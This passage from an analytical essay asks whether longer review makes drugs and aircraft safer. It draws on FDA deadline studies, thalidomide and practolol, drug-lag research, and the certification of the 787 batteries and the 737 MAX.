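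The team then looked at what happened to 337 drugs after they went on sale. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at any other time. They also had more safety alerts. These estimates adjust for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status and the company's experience. But withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate is very imprecise. Its published standard error implies a 95% range from about 1.5 to 32.

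Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from the final stage of the review, when the FDA consults outside advisers and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained that they had too little time for this work and described a rush to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were less likely than earlier drugs to go before an advisory committee. Committee meetings also seemed rarer for drugs approved just before a deadline, but that difference was statistically significant in only one of the team's two models.

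A rushed review can lead to injuries even if the FDA was right to approve the drug, because the label may contain mistakes. The FDA approves a drug at particular doses for particular patients, and the label lists who shouldn't take it. A reviewer who runs out of time may accept a dose that is too high or miss a dangerous interaction with another medicine.

The best evidence from other researchers comes from Downing and colleagues, who followed 222 drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. The medical news site Healio (2017) reported three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications over a median of 11.7 years, affecting 32% of the products. According to a BMJ summary, the 52 products approved within 60 days of their deadline had 1.9 times as many safety events as the others. Products reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events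 as those with longer reviews.

The result for short reviews is more surprising. Standard reviews hardly ever finish in under 200 days, so these were mostly priority drugs, which usually have more safety problems. Their applications may simply have been the clearest ones, with a large benefit and few open questions, so the result doesn't show that a quick review makes a drug safer. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that each additional month of review prevents some harm. Taking it together with Doernberg's result for reviews of over 400 days, there is no range of review times in which the safety record steadily improves as reviews get longer.

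FDA staff have continued to dispute the deadline effect. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) tested whether facts available during the review could predict which drugs would later be withdrawn or receive a boxed warning. Its authors included Nardinelli and Lanthier, who had signed the 2008 reply. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the study covered more than 200 conventional small-molecule drugs submitted after November 1997, of which 11 were later withdrawn and 30 received a boxed warning. Neither trial size nor closeness to the deadline predicted either outcome, but priority status and having a boxed warning from the start did.

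This is a serious challenge, but 11 withdrawals are too few to rule out even a doubling of the risk. Downing and colleagues had about three times as many events because they also counted safety communications and included biologics. Schick's sample also leaves out the first years of the deadlines, which Carpenter's includes. On balance, drugs approved just before a deadline probably had more problems in some periods, but the sevenfold figure for withdrawals is probably too high.

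### The December rush

Drugs approved near a deadline aren't a random sample, because the FDA may settle the easy cases early and reach the deadline with the hard ones. Cohen, Gurun and Li therefore looked at the end of the calendar year, a source of pressure unrelated to any drug's own schedule. No regulator in their study had a formal quota for December, and the FDA's reporting year ends in September.

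Drug approvals surge in December. In the United States, 15% of approvals since 1980 came in that month, about twice the average for other months. In a sample from the European Union, Britain, Japan, China and South Korea, the figure was 21%. Smaller surges came at the ends of months, before Thanksgiving in the United States and before the Lunar New Year in Asia. The authors think regulators like to finish pending reviews before a break.

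Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than drugs for the same diseases approved at other times. The difference appeared in both the United States and the European Union, although the American estimate is only borderline significant with all controls included. It was larger in years when an unusually large share of approvals came in December. The December drugs were no more novel than others, and the difference remained after controlling for market size.

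Cohen and colleagues also checked whether companies timed risky applications to fall due in December. They found no sign of this, since drugs *due* in December had no more adverse effects than the rest. That result is also a problem for their own explanation, because if a December rush makes reviews careless, drugs due then should show at least some of the effect. The effect may be too diluted to detect, because many drugs are not approved in the month they are due. Or perhaps regulators choose which pending applications to clear before the holidays, and that choice explains part of the difference in adverse effects.

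Cohen and colleagues roughly estimated how many deaths the December rush might cause. Regulators in the United States and the European Union approve about 77 drugs each December, and an ordinary drug has about 1,200 adverse-effect reports. If each December drug has 20% more, that adds about 18,500 reports, and if 7.6% of them involve a death, as in the American data, that is about 1,400 deaths a year. Under other assumptions the total reaches 9,000. Both estimates assume that the drug caused a real injury in every additional report. The estimates also leave out the patients who benefited from earlier access, so Cohen and colleagues don't claim that the rush does more harm than good overall.

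One of their proposed remedies is a "holding tank", in which drugs approved in the December rush would wait until reviewers checked them again in early January, before sales could begin. The hold would last a few weeks, and all of its benefit would come from the second review. They also suggest limiting each month's approvals to twice the recent average, which would spread out the work without making the typical review longer.

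### Why rare harms surface years later

Even a perfect review can't find a harm that doesn't appear in the evidence submitted for approval. In Downing's sample, the median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years. An older study found that half of all new boxed warnings came more than seven years after a drug's launch. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review article that cites this study, reports that a new drug had a 20% chance of a boxed warning or a withdrawal over 25 years.

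The psoriasis drug Raptiva, one of the three withdrawals in Downing's sample, increased the risk of a rare, fatal brain infection, according to Drug Discovery & Development's *One in Three Drugs Found to Pose Safety Risks Post FDA Approval*. The rule of three shows why trials with a few thousand patients can easily miss such a harm, but it may take years to surface even after the drug is in wide use. Suppose a drug causes a fatal infection in 1 of every 10,000 patients and 50,000 people start taking it each year, which leads to about five cases a year. If doctors recognise and report one in ten, the FDA will receive about one report every two years. It may need several reports to tell a pattern from a coincidence, and a longer review would only postpone the first one.

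The other two withdrawals, the arthritis drug Bextra and the bowel drug Zelnorm, involved heart and circulation problems. These are common in people who take no drugs, so it is hard to tell from individual reports whether a drug caused them. Schick and colleagues concluded that most later withdrawals and boxed warnings "are not discernible during a pre-marketing review". Their conclusion applies to the data that companies now submit, and larger trials might reveal more.

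Doernberg found that drugs for rare diseases took about eight times as long as other drugs to reach their first safety action. These drugs may be safer, but it is more likely that their harms are slow to appear because so few people take them.

The FDA's monitoring of drugs after approval may matter too. In 2007 Congress strengthened the agency's powers to monitor drugs on sale and to require further studies. Among drugs that faced safety action within five years, the median time to the first action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. If that reflects quicker detection, it would spare many patients harm. But when Doernberg and colleagues looked at all the drugs and adjusted for their characteristics, the difference between the periods was not statistically significant.

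### Accelerated approval and the new vouchers

The FDA can also save time by asking for less evidence. Under accelerated approval, introduced in 1992, a company can win approval for a drug against a serious disease by showing an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For example, it can show that a cancer drug shrinks tumours instead of showing that patients live longer. The company must then confirm the benefit in trials after the drug is on sale. Accelerated approval shortens the trials before approval much more than it shortens the review. The FDA approved 133 new drugs this way between 1992 and 2022, and 89 of them were for cancer or immune disorders.

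Safety problems have been common among drugs with accelerated approval. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (2026) covers 52 cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them (69%), and the median time to the first action was 2.2 years. The 69% is not comparable with Downing's 32% because it includes ordinary new label warnings, which account for most of the actions. Only six of the drugs received a new boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons. In Downing's data, which count the same events for every drug, products with accelerated approval had 2.2 times as many safety events as others.

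Some of that excess is a risk that patients with fatal diseases knowingly accepted, but they get no benefit from taking it if the drug doesn't work. Carpenter and colleagues quote an AIDS activist who campaigned for faster access and later regretted it because the result was toxic drugs on the market without rigorous evidence that they helped.

Regulators can also speed up development by giving a drug more attention. Since 2012 the FDA has offered "breakthrough therapy" status to drugs with promising early results, and senior staff then advise the company throughout its trials. According to ITIF, this cut time in late-stage trials by 23%. Researchers who studied the programme saw no evidence that the drugs were less safe. But Doernberg and colleagues found that breakthrough drugs reached their first safety action in about a tenth of the time other drugs took. Both findings could be right,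 since an important new drug quickly gains many users and close scrutiny, which would reveal any harms sooner.

The most ambitious attempt to shorten the review itself began in June 2025, when the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher. Companies whose products serve what the agency considers national health priorities can receive a decision in one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. An older kind of voucher provides only a priority review; companies earn it by developing drugs for neglected tropical or rare childhood diseases and can sell it to one another. A company with a new voucher submits its manufacturing data and draft label at least 60 days before the rest of the application, so the agency can read them before the official review period begins. A team from across the agency then discusses the application at a one-day meeting.

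The scheme doesn't formally lower the standard of evidence, so it comes closer than accelerated approval to changing only the review time. The deadline studies suggest that its main danger is pressure on reviewers. A target of one or two months leaves little time for advisory committees or for arguments over a label, and this work seems to suffer when reviews are rushed. The FDA can extend the review if the data are incomplete or the results ambiguous, but how much protection that gives depends on whether reviewers feel free to ask for more time when the agency's leaders have promised speed.

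It is too early to settle the question from these drugs' safety records. By December 2026 no drug approved under the programme could have been on sale for more than about 18 months. In Downing's sample, about one in twelve products had a safety event within two and a half years of approval, a quarter of those that ever had one. Even if the one-month reviews were careless, most of the drugs approved after them would still have clean records.

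## Does watching a drug in use abroad before approving it prevent harm?

A drug lag can supply new evidence from patients abroad, unlike a longer review of the same trials. If watching a drug in use protects people, the effect should be easiest to see in drug lags.

### Thalidomide

The German company Grünenthal launched thalidomide in West Germany in 1957 as a sleeping pill. According to the historian Warsh (2018), it seemed so harmless that shops sold it without a prescription, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. On 12 September 1960 the American distributor, William S. Merrell, applied to the FDA for approval. The drug's success in Europe made the application look routine, so the agency gave it to its newest medical officer, Frances Oldham Kelsey. Merrell hoped for a approval before the holidays, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping Watch*.

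A chemist, a pharmacologist and Kelsey studied the application, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. They had 60 days to object before approval became automatic. Kelsey had no data showing that thalidomide was dangerous. Babies in Europe were already being born with severe injuries, but neither Kelsey nor Merrell knew about them that autumn, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* Kelsey objected because the evidence of safety was poor. Each time Merrell sent more evidence, she found it inadequate and asked again, which restarted the 60 days.

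Kelsey's most specific worry was nerve damage. On 25 May 1961 she wrote to Merrell that the company apparently knew of evidence of such damage and had not plainly disclosed this in its application. She recalled in a memoir, quoted in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024), that her contact there thought the letter "slightly libelous". The standoff lasted until November 1961. By then researchers in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to clusters of babies whose hands and feet grew directly from their shoulders and hips, a pattern described in FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*.

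Thalidomide injured more than 2,500 babies in Germany and 17 in the United States, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The drug never went on sale in the United States, but Merrell had given tablets to doctors there to try on their patients, and some women had obtained the drug abroad.

The decisive evidence that thalidomide caused birth defects came from countries where pregnant women had been taking it for years, not from Kelsey's questions. Merrell might have settled the matter of nerve damage with a warning on the label, and the drug would then have gone on sale. But without the delay her questions caused, Merrell could have started selling it in mid-November 1960, a year before the link to birth defects was discovered.

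We can roughly estimate how many injuries that year prevented. West Germany had about 4 million births while thalidomide was on sale, so 2,500 injured babies is about 1 in 1,600. The United States had more than 4 million births a year. If American women had used the drug as much as German women did, one year of sales would have injured about 2,600 babies.

The delay prevented these injuries only because the drug had been in use in Germany long before Merrell applied for approval. If Merrell had applied in 1957 and Kelsey had delayed approval for the same 14 months, the delay would have ended well before anyone linked the drug to the injuries.

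### What Britain gained and lost by going first

Congress responded to thalidomide with the 1962 amendments, which required proof that a drug works. Wardell and Lasagna point out in their 1975 book *Regulation and Drug Development* that this requirement would not have prevented a similar disaster. Thalidomide was an effective sedative. Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, set out to measure what the country gained from slower approval.

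*Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) compared the availability of 180 new drugs, from nine areas of medicine, in the two countries from 1962 to 1971. By the end of 1971, 82 of the drugs were on sale in both countries. Britain had 43 of these first, by an average of 2.8 years, and the United States had 25 first, by an average of 2.4 years. The other 14 reached both countries in the same year. Another 77 drugs were available only in Britain and 21 only in the United States.

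Wardell (1974), in *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag*, found that Britain, which had early access to new drugs, did suffer more harm from them, but that this was a very small part of all the harm drugs caused. Investigators followed up 100 randomly chosen British reports of adverse reactions and judged that drugs had probably caused 14 deaths. In all 14 cases, the drug had been on sale in Britain for at least ten years, and American doctors could prescribe it too. New Zealand introduced drugs in much the same pattern as Britain and had the world's highest rate of reporting adverse reactions. Only 6.5% of the 93 deaths reported there over four years involved a new drug and had no older drug as a likely cause.

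New drugs caused few of the deaths in these figures, but that doesn't mean they were safe, because old drugs had far more users. If new drugs made up 1% of prescriptions and 6.5% of deaths, they would have caused about seven times as many deaths per prescription as the others. To compare the drugs' risks, Wardell would have needed to know how many people took each one.

Britain also had a better system for detecting harmful drug reactions. Its doctors reported nearly ten times as many suspected reactions per person as American doctors did. The manufacturer of benziodarone, a drug for angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart), withdrew it two and a half years after its launch because of only 11 cases of jaundice. Wardell therefore credited Britain's success to early approval and close monitoring together.

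A country can also learn from foreign patients without delaying approval. In 1966 and 1969, the FDA warned that contraceptive pills, which American women were already using, could cause blood clots. It relied entirely on British and Scandinavian studies. But foreign evidence prevents harm only if someone acts on it. During the 1960s, deaths from asthma rose sharply in Britain, apparently because patients were overusing their inhalers. An Australian warning three years earlier might have saved lives if the British authorities had given it more weight.

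### Practolol and the other beta-blockers

The strongest case for the American lag after thalidomide came from the beta-blockers, which slow the heart and reduce its workload. Doctors use them for angina, high blood pressure and abnormal heart rhythms. Propranolol reached Britain in 1965. The FDA approved it in 1968, but only for certain rhythm disorders and a few rarer conditions. It added angina in 1973 and had still not approved the drug for high blood pressure in 1975.

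The British company ICI launched practolol in 1970 under the name Eraldin. Practolol acted more selectively on the heart than propranolol, so doctors could give it to some patients with asthma or heart failure who couldn't safely take that drug. Practolol was never on general sale in the United States.

A minister told Parliament that Britain's drug safety committee learned in June 1974 that practolol might be causing skin and eye disorders (Hansard). ICI warned doctors in July and again in October. In December a letter in *The Lancet* described another effect, sclerosing peritonitis, in which scarring in the lining of the abdomen can block the bowel. *Untoward effects associated with practolol administration*, by the eye specialist Wright (1975), describes 27 patients with damaged eyes, three of whom had lost much of their sight. *An instructive example of a long-latency adverse drug reaction*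 (Mann, 2007) dates the drug's withdrawal to December 1975, although hospitals could still use it for some life-threatening conditions.

By November 1978 the committee had received 2,185 reports of suspected reactions, which included about 1,130 mentions of eye damage and 197 of sclerosing peritonitis (Hansard, 1978). An earlier review had identified 14 deaths among the patients reported, 12 of them in patients with gut damage (Hansard, 1976). The health minister said the animal studies had been satisfactory but had not predicted any of these reactions. *Testing times*, a study of the disaster, also blames British regulators for being slow to issue warnings and for wanting certainty before they would withdraw a drug.

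American patients escaped nearly all of this harm, and the FDA cited practolol as evidence that the lag was useful. In a 1979 article, *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies?*, Wardell replied that practolol would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors used it well in heart attack patients. A trial of heart attack survivors gave this claim some support. Fewer of those taking practolol died, although almost all of the reduction was in patients whose attack had damaged the front of the heart.

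The 10,000 lives and the 14 deaths are not directly comparable, however. The 14 included only deaths that had been reported and linked to the drug, while the estimate of 10,000 assumed nearly ideal use across a whole country. The benefit probably came from beta-blockers in general, but the damage to eyes and gut was specific to practolol. American patients would have done best with wider use of propranolol, early access to its other successors and no practolol.

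Nobody could have known in 1970 which beta-blocker would prove harmful, so the United States kept out the good ones too. Large American trials of every beta-blocker except propranolol stopped for a time because the drugs were suspected of causing tumours in one strain of mouse. By June 1975 other countries had nearly a dozen newer beta-blockers, while American doctors still had only propranolol. Wardell and Lasagna objected that the number of people already taking these drugs abroad far exceeded the number of mice any laboratory could test, and that the FDA should have studied those patients instead. The delay had made evidence from patients abroad available, but the FDA gave more weight to the mouse studies.

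Practolol also shows that a lag must be long to work. The drug was on sale for about four years before the safety committee recognised the danger. If it had reached the United States after the average British lead of 2.8 years, American doctors would already have been prescribing it for more than a year when the danger was recognised. Thalidomide's dangers also took about four years to recognise, as did the typical safety event in Downing's sample. A lag of ordinary length would therefore have been too short to reveal most of these problems, and it would have delayed every good drug by the same amount.

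### Putting a price on the delay

The economist Sam Peltzman estimated the harm from such delays in a 1973 study of the 1962 amendments. According to Wardell and Lasagna, he found that a two-year delay to the first effective tuberculosis drugs would have led to 13,000 more deaths and cost the country $2 billion. The same delay to a hypothetical drug that gradually reduced deaths from heart disease by 10% would have cost $2.5 billion.

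These examples show how much can be lost by delaying a very successful drug, but few new drugs are as valuable as the first cure for a common fatal disease. The examples also leave out harmful drugs that the same delay might have stopped. To estimate the typical effect of delay, Peltzman would have had to average over the successes, the failures and the many drugs that differ little from existing ones.

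Peltzman's broader estimate, that the amendments cost consumers at least $250 million to $350 million a year, or about 6% of drug sales, depended on comparing the periods before and after 1962. Wardell and Lasagna had compared countries instead, because science and medical practice also change over time, so a fall in the number of new drugs after 1962 might not be due to the law. But countries differ in more than their regulators.

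*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, a working paper by Philipson and colleagues that led to a 2008 article, examined the opposite change, the faster reviews that followed the 1992 user-fee law. It estimated that drug companies gained $11 billion to $13 billion and consumers gained $5 billion to $19 billion. The consumer range is wide because it depends on how much companies can raise prices while a drug is under patent.

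Olson argues that the estimate of what consumers gain by getting drugs sooner is probably too high because it ignores insurance. Economists usually infer what a product is worth to people from how much they buy at a given price. But an insured patient who pays $10 for a $100 prescription may fill it even if the drug is worth only $20 to them. Assuming that the drug is worth at least its full price therefore exaggerates the patient's gain.

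### What happened when the lag closed

The lag continued for many years after Wardell's studies. *The drug lag*, a 1989 update, found that Britain was still ahead by an average of 1.9 years from 1983 to 1987, the same as in the previous five years. The gap was 5.1 years for respiratory drugs and 0.8 years for drugs against infections.

After 1992, the FDA had fewer chances to watch new drugs in use abroad before approving them, because companies launched more of them first in the United States. *PDUFA and Initial U.S. Drug Launches* (Olson, 2009) cites figures showing that first launches in the United States rose from 44 in 1982–1992 to 156 in 1993–2003, while those in the European Union fell from 260 to 151. Olson estimated that shorter FDA reviews made a first launch in the United States 14% more likely, and that other changes linked to the user-fee law had a larger effect.

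If foreign experience had been protecting Americans, losing it should have led to more injuries. Olson (2013), in *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag*, tested this with drugs that the FDA approved from 1990 to 2004. She compared the number of serious reactions reported in each drug's first two years on the American market with its launch lag, the time between its first sale anywhere and its American approval. Drugs with longer lags had fewer reported serious reactions, as we would expect if doctors and companies had learned from patients abroad. Her 2008 study of a slightly shorter period had suggested the same relationship.

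But she also found that drugs launched first in the United States, which had no foreign record, had fewer serious reactions than drugs launched first abroad. Among the less novel drugs, the estimated coefficient was −0.54, with a standard error of 0.22. In the usual model for counts, this means about 42% fewer reports (e^−0.54 ≈ 0.58), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 62% fewer. The estimate for novel drugs was almost the same, at −0.53.

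Olson was surprised by this, and suggests that companies may launch a drug first in the United States when they have an especially strong application. If so, safer drugs tend to launch there first, and the launch order itself doesn't improve their safety. As the lag closed, American patients would have lost some useful foreign evidence but received more drugs that were good to begin with, which may be why no obvious wave of injuries followed.

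The result for longer lags could be biased in either direction. The FDA particularly encourages doctors to report unexpected reactions. After five years of use abroad, a drug's side effects are well known, so American doctors may report them less often even if they are just as common. That would make long lags look more protective than they are. But Olson could study only drugs that the FDA approved. Her data leave out any drug that did so much damage abroad that it never reached the American market, which could make lags look less protective. Thalidomide, the best example of a lag preventing harm, would have been left out in the 1960s for this reason.

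### Someone has to go first

Other countries can now observe new drugs in use in the United States before approving them, as the United States once did with drugs in Europe. Nearly 85% of the new drugs sold in the United States arrive there before they reach other countries or in the same quarter, according to ASPE, the health department's policy office. Drugs launched first in the United States reach other countries about a year later on average.

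Those countries have mostly not chosen to wait. Researchers told The Brown Daily Herald (*New Brown study examines why the US often gets drugs*, 2026) that regulators take similar amounts of time, and that much of the gap exists because companies apply to some of them later. Price is one reason. Danzon, Wang and Wang (2003) followed 85 new drugs across 25 markets and found that companies made only about 55% of the possible launches. A low price in one country can lower prices elsewhere, so a company may prefer to launch there late or not at all. Whatever caused the lag, patients in the later country still benefit from the earlier country's experience.

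A lag may reduce the total number of injuries or only change who suffers them, depending on how people discover the harm. Suppose a drug would injure 1,000 people a year in each of two countries, and doctors recognise the danger only after 2,000 injuries. If both countries launch at once, each has 1,000 injuries within a year. If the second country waits, the first has all 2,000 over two years, so the lag moves 1,000 injuries from one country to the other without reducing the total.

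Now suppose the harm takes two years to recognise however many people take the drug, perhaps because it develops slowly. A lag then prevents harm, because launching in both countries injures 4,000 people, while launching in one injures 2,000. Thalidomide and practolol were partly like this, since birth defects appear months after the mother takes the drug and practolol's damage to the gut could take years to emerge. The first country could get the same benefit by starting with fewer patients, without asking another country to take the risk for it.

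Each regulator has an incentive to let another country approve a drug first, because the first country's citizens bear the risk and every country can learn from the results. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) argue that the FDA is already too averse to drugs with uncertain risks. They say that if two drugs look equally risky on average, a regulator should prefer the less well understood one, because there is more to learn from its use. A regulator that considers only its own patients will undervalue this knowledge, since much of the benefit goes to people in other countries.

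Several countries now rely formally on foreign approvals. Since January 2024, Britain's International Recognition Procedure has let the regulator base its decision on an approval from the United States, the European Union or one of several other trusted authorities, with a target of 60 days for the simplest cases. The Fraser Institute's *The Case for Mutual Recognition of Drug Approvals* recommends a similar approach for Canada. These schemes mainly save the second regulator from repeating the first one's work. If the second approval comes two months after the first, the second regulator has another agency's judgement of the trials but hardly any evidence from patients who have used the drug since the first approval.

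A regulator could instead require several years of foreign use before approving a drug. This might be sensible for one country, provided its patients could tolerate the wait. But if every country did the same, no drug could ever meet the requirement, and nobody would learn anything from the delay.

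## Does aviation safety come from long certification or from hours flown?

Aircraft rarely come to the FAA with a long record of use abroad, because other countries usually wait for the regulator in the manufacturer's own country to approve a design. The FAA therefore has to judge a new airliner from calculations, laboratory tests and at most a few thousand hours of test flights. Airlines then fly it for millions of hours, and engineers learn about many of its faults from those flights.

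### From application to certificate

The American manufacturer Boeing needed more than eight years to certify the 787, a long-range airliner. The NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) follows the aircraft's batteries through the whole process. (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA.)

Boeing applied for a type certificate on 28 March 2003. The FAA then had to settle the certification basis, the set of requirements the design must meet. Most of these come from the standing rules for large airliners, but those rules may not cover a new feature. In September 2004 Boeing told the agency that it planned to use lithium-ion batteries, which no large airliner then carried as permanent, rechargeable equipment. The FAA found that its battery rules didn't cover the ways such batteries can fail. In September 2007, three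 years after Boeing raised the subject, it issued nine special conditions, which are extra requirements for one design.

Meanwhile Boeing drew up a certification plan, which set out the tests and analyses that would show compliance with each requirement. The FAA approved the first version in December 2005. Boeing also had to assess how each system could fail and how often. Failures with worse consequences must be rarer. A failure that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and one that might seriously injure a few people must happen less than once in 10 million.

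No test programme can demonstrate such rates directly. By the rule of three, supporting the first figure would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and design the aircraft so that several would have to fail together to cause such a failure. If two devices fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This reasoning does not hold if one fault can disable both devices, or if the designers rely on a single device without realising how much depends on it.

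Boeing's own staff did much of the checking. Federal law lets the FAA delegate this work, and the agency authorised some Boeing engineers to witness tests and determine on its behalf that particular items complied with regulations. Only the FAA can issue the certificate. Delegation saves the agency from employing thousands more engineers, but it means an aircraft can spend years in certification without the government looking closely at most of it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing had too much sway vetting its own planes, FAA was warned* (2019), federal auditors concluded in 2012 that the FAA hadn't done enough to hold Boeing accountable, and many FAA employees told the auditors they had faced retaliation for speaking up.

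The process ends with flight tests and a final check of the paperwork. The 787 received its certificate on 26 August 2011. A new version of an existing aircraft goes through a shorter procedure for an amended certificate, which concentrates on what has changed. Boeing used that procedure for the 737 MAX family, which descends from a 1960s design. According to the Department of Transportation, Boeing applied for the certificate for the first member of the family, the MAX 8, in January 2012 and received it in March 2017.

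| Aircraft | Starting point | Certificate | Years | Early record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus A320 | Launch, March 1984 | February 1988 | 3.9 | Three fatal crashes in under four years of service |
| Boeing 777 | Launch, October 1990 | April 1995 | 4.5 | No passenger killed in an accident for 18 years |
| Boeing 787-8 | Application, March 2003 | August 2011 | 8.4 | Two battery failures in 15 months, no deaths |
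| Boeing 737 MAX 8 | Application, January 2012 | March 2017 | 5.2 | Two crashes in 22 months, 346 deaths |

The table does not support the idea that longer certification leads to safer early service, though four aircraft are too few to establish a pattern and the starting points differ. The 777 took about as long as the A320 and a little over half as long as the 787. Investigators attributed the early A320 crashes mainly to crews who misunderstood or mishandled a new kind of automated cockpit, mistakes that a manufacturer's test pilots are unlikely to make.

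### The 787's batteries

On 7 January 2013, cleaners noticed smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 that had just flown from Tokyo to Boston. One of its two large batteries was on fire. Nine days later another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after a battery of the same model failed in flight. Nobody died in either incident.

In the Boston battery, one cell had short-circuited internally and overheated, and the heat spread to the other seven. Boeing had predicted that a cell would vent (burst open and release its contents) about once in 10 million flight hours. The whole fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours when a second battery failed. At the predicted rate, the chance of two or more failures by then was about 1 in 74,000. The actual rate, roughly one failure in 26,000 hours, was nearly 400 times the prediction.

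The prediction came from the battery's Japanese manufacturer, GS Yuasa, which had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, none of which had failed. But industrial cells don't go through the pressure changes of a flight, for instance, and the NTSB found no documented comparison of the two settings.

Boeing also believed that a failure in one cell wouldn't affect the others. It based this mainly on a single test from November 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a nail into one cell and the neighbouring cells got warm but didn't vent. The test used an early version of the battery at a mild temperature, and the battery wasn't electrically grounded as it would be in the aircraft. After the fires, Japanese investigators did the nail test on three batteries, two of them grounded. The failure spread to other cells in both grounded batteries, one of which was tested at only 86°F (30°C).

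Nearly five years passed between GS Yuasa's nail test and the certificate, so there was plenty of time to repeat the test. There were also warnings. In the same month as the test, a development battery caught fire at the company that made the charger, and in 2009 a cell vented during a test of the whole electrical system. The FAA knew of both events, and after each one the companies redesigned the battery system to prevent improper charging. The long certification produced evidence, but engineers used it to remove the causes they suspected and didn't examine what would happen if a cell failed for some other reason.

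More flight testing would probably not have exposed the problem. At a rate of one failure per 26,000 flight hours, a 2,000-hour test programme has about a 7% chance of including a failure, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 78,000 hours. A test that forces a cell to fail, with the battery installed as it is in the aircraft, takes very little time. The NTSB recommended requiring that test, and also asked the FAA to bring in independent experts early in the certification of new technology.

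Service experience quickly led to a solution. The FAA grounded American 787s on the day of the second incident, and other countries grounded theirs. Boeing put more insulation between the cells and enclosed each battery in a steel box with a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft. The FAA's order allowing flights to resume took effect 100 days after the grounding. Investigators still didn't know exactly why the cells had short-circuited, but the new design was meant to keep the aircraft safe even if a cell short-circuited again.

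People disagreed about how badly certification had failed. In its statement of probable cause, quoted by FlightGlobal, the NTSB blamed Boeing's design requirements and the FAA's failure to notice what was missing from them. The FAA and Boeing concluded in a joint 2014 review that the 787 was soundly designed and that they had effective ways of correcting problems before and after certification. Their conclusion about correcting problems is easier to accept than their conclusion about the design. The problem came to light while the fleet was still small, because Boeing can build only a few large aircraft a month. Slow production works as an unintended form of staged release.

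### The 737 MAX

A 737 MAX 8 crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. Both accidents involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air. In both cases the sensor gave false readings, and the software kept pushing the nose down until the pilots could no longer counteract it. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020) noted that every MAX has two of these sensors, but Boeing designed MCAS to use only one at a time.

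Boeing's engineers considered that MCAS might activate by mistake, but they assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and switch the system off. Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by triggering MCAS directly. It didn't simulate a broken sensor, which would also have set off several confusing alarms at once. Boeing also didn't tell the FAA that in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result catastrophic.

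The FAA also lost track of information it had received. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that Boeing mentioned MCAS at meetings with the agency in 2012 and 2013 but didn't emphasise it among the other changes to the aircraft. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended the system to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. Courthouse News reported that the government's flight-test staff knew about changes to the flight controls, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not.

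Boeing would almost certainly have missed the fault even if it had spent more time on test flights. The MAX fleet had made roughly half a million flights by March 2019, so the fatal sequence occurred about once in 250,000 flights. With 1,000 test flights, Boeing would have had a 0.4% chance of encountering it. A simulator session with a failed sensor and an ordinary airline crew could have revealed the fault in an afternoon, at any point in the five years.

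There is a better argument for more time, which is that haste affected people's decisions. The House committee's investigators found evidence of pressure to keep to the schedule throughout the programme. Boeing was in a hurry to compete with a new version of the A320, and it wanted to spare airlines the expense of simulator training for their pilots. Business Jet Traveler quotes the committee as finding "multiple missed opportunities" to put the aircraft on a safer course. Without that pressure, some engineers might have pressed their doubts further. But according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, the investigators also found that Boeing withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. An extra year of review doesn't help much if the reviewers don't know which system to look at. (Republicans on the committee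 called the report partisan.)

### Certification after the 2020 reform

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, and it limits what the agency can delegate before reviewing a critical design feature itself. Manufacturers must assess how a failure in one system would affect the others, and use realistic assumptions about how pilots respond. The FAA must also approve the company engineers who act on its behalf. The Act doesn't set a minimum length for certification.

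Certification has become much slower. The smallest MAX, the 737-7, first flew in March 2018 and won approval on 3 August 2026, more than eight years later. Corry (2026), in *EIGHT years later*, reports that Boeing had to update the flight-control software, improve the warnings to pilots and redesign the system that keeps ice off the engines. The work included 441 test flights totalling 686 hours. That is less than a month of continuous flying, so most of the eight years were spent on redesign, analysis and waiting.

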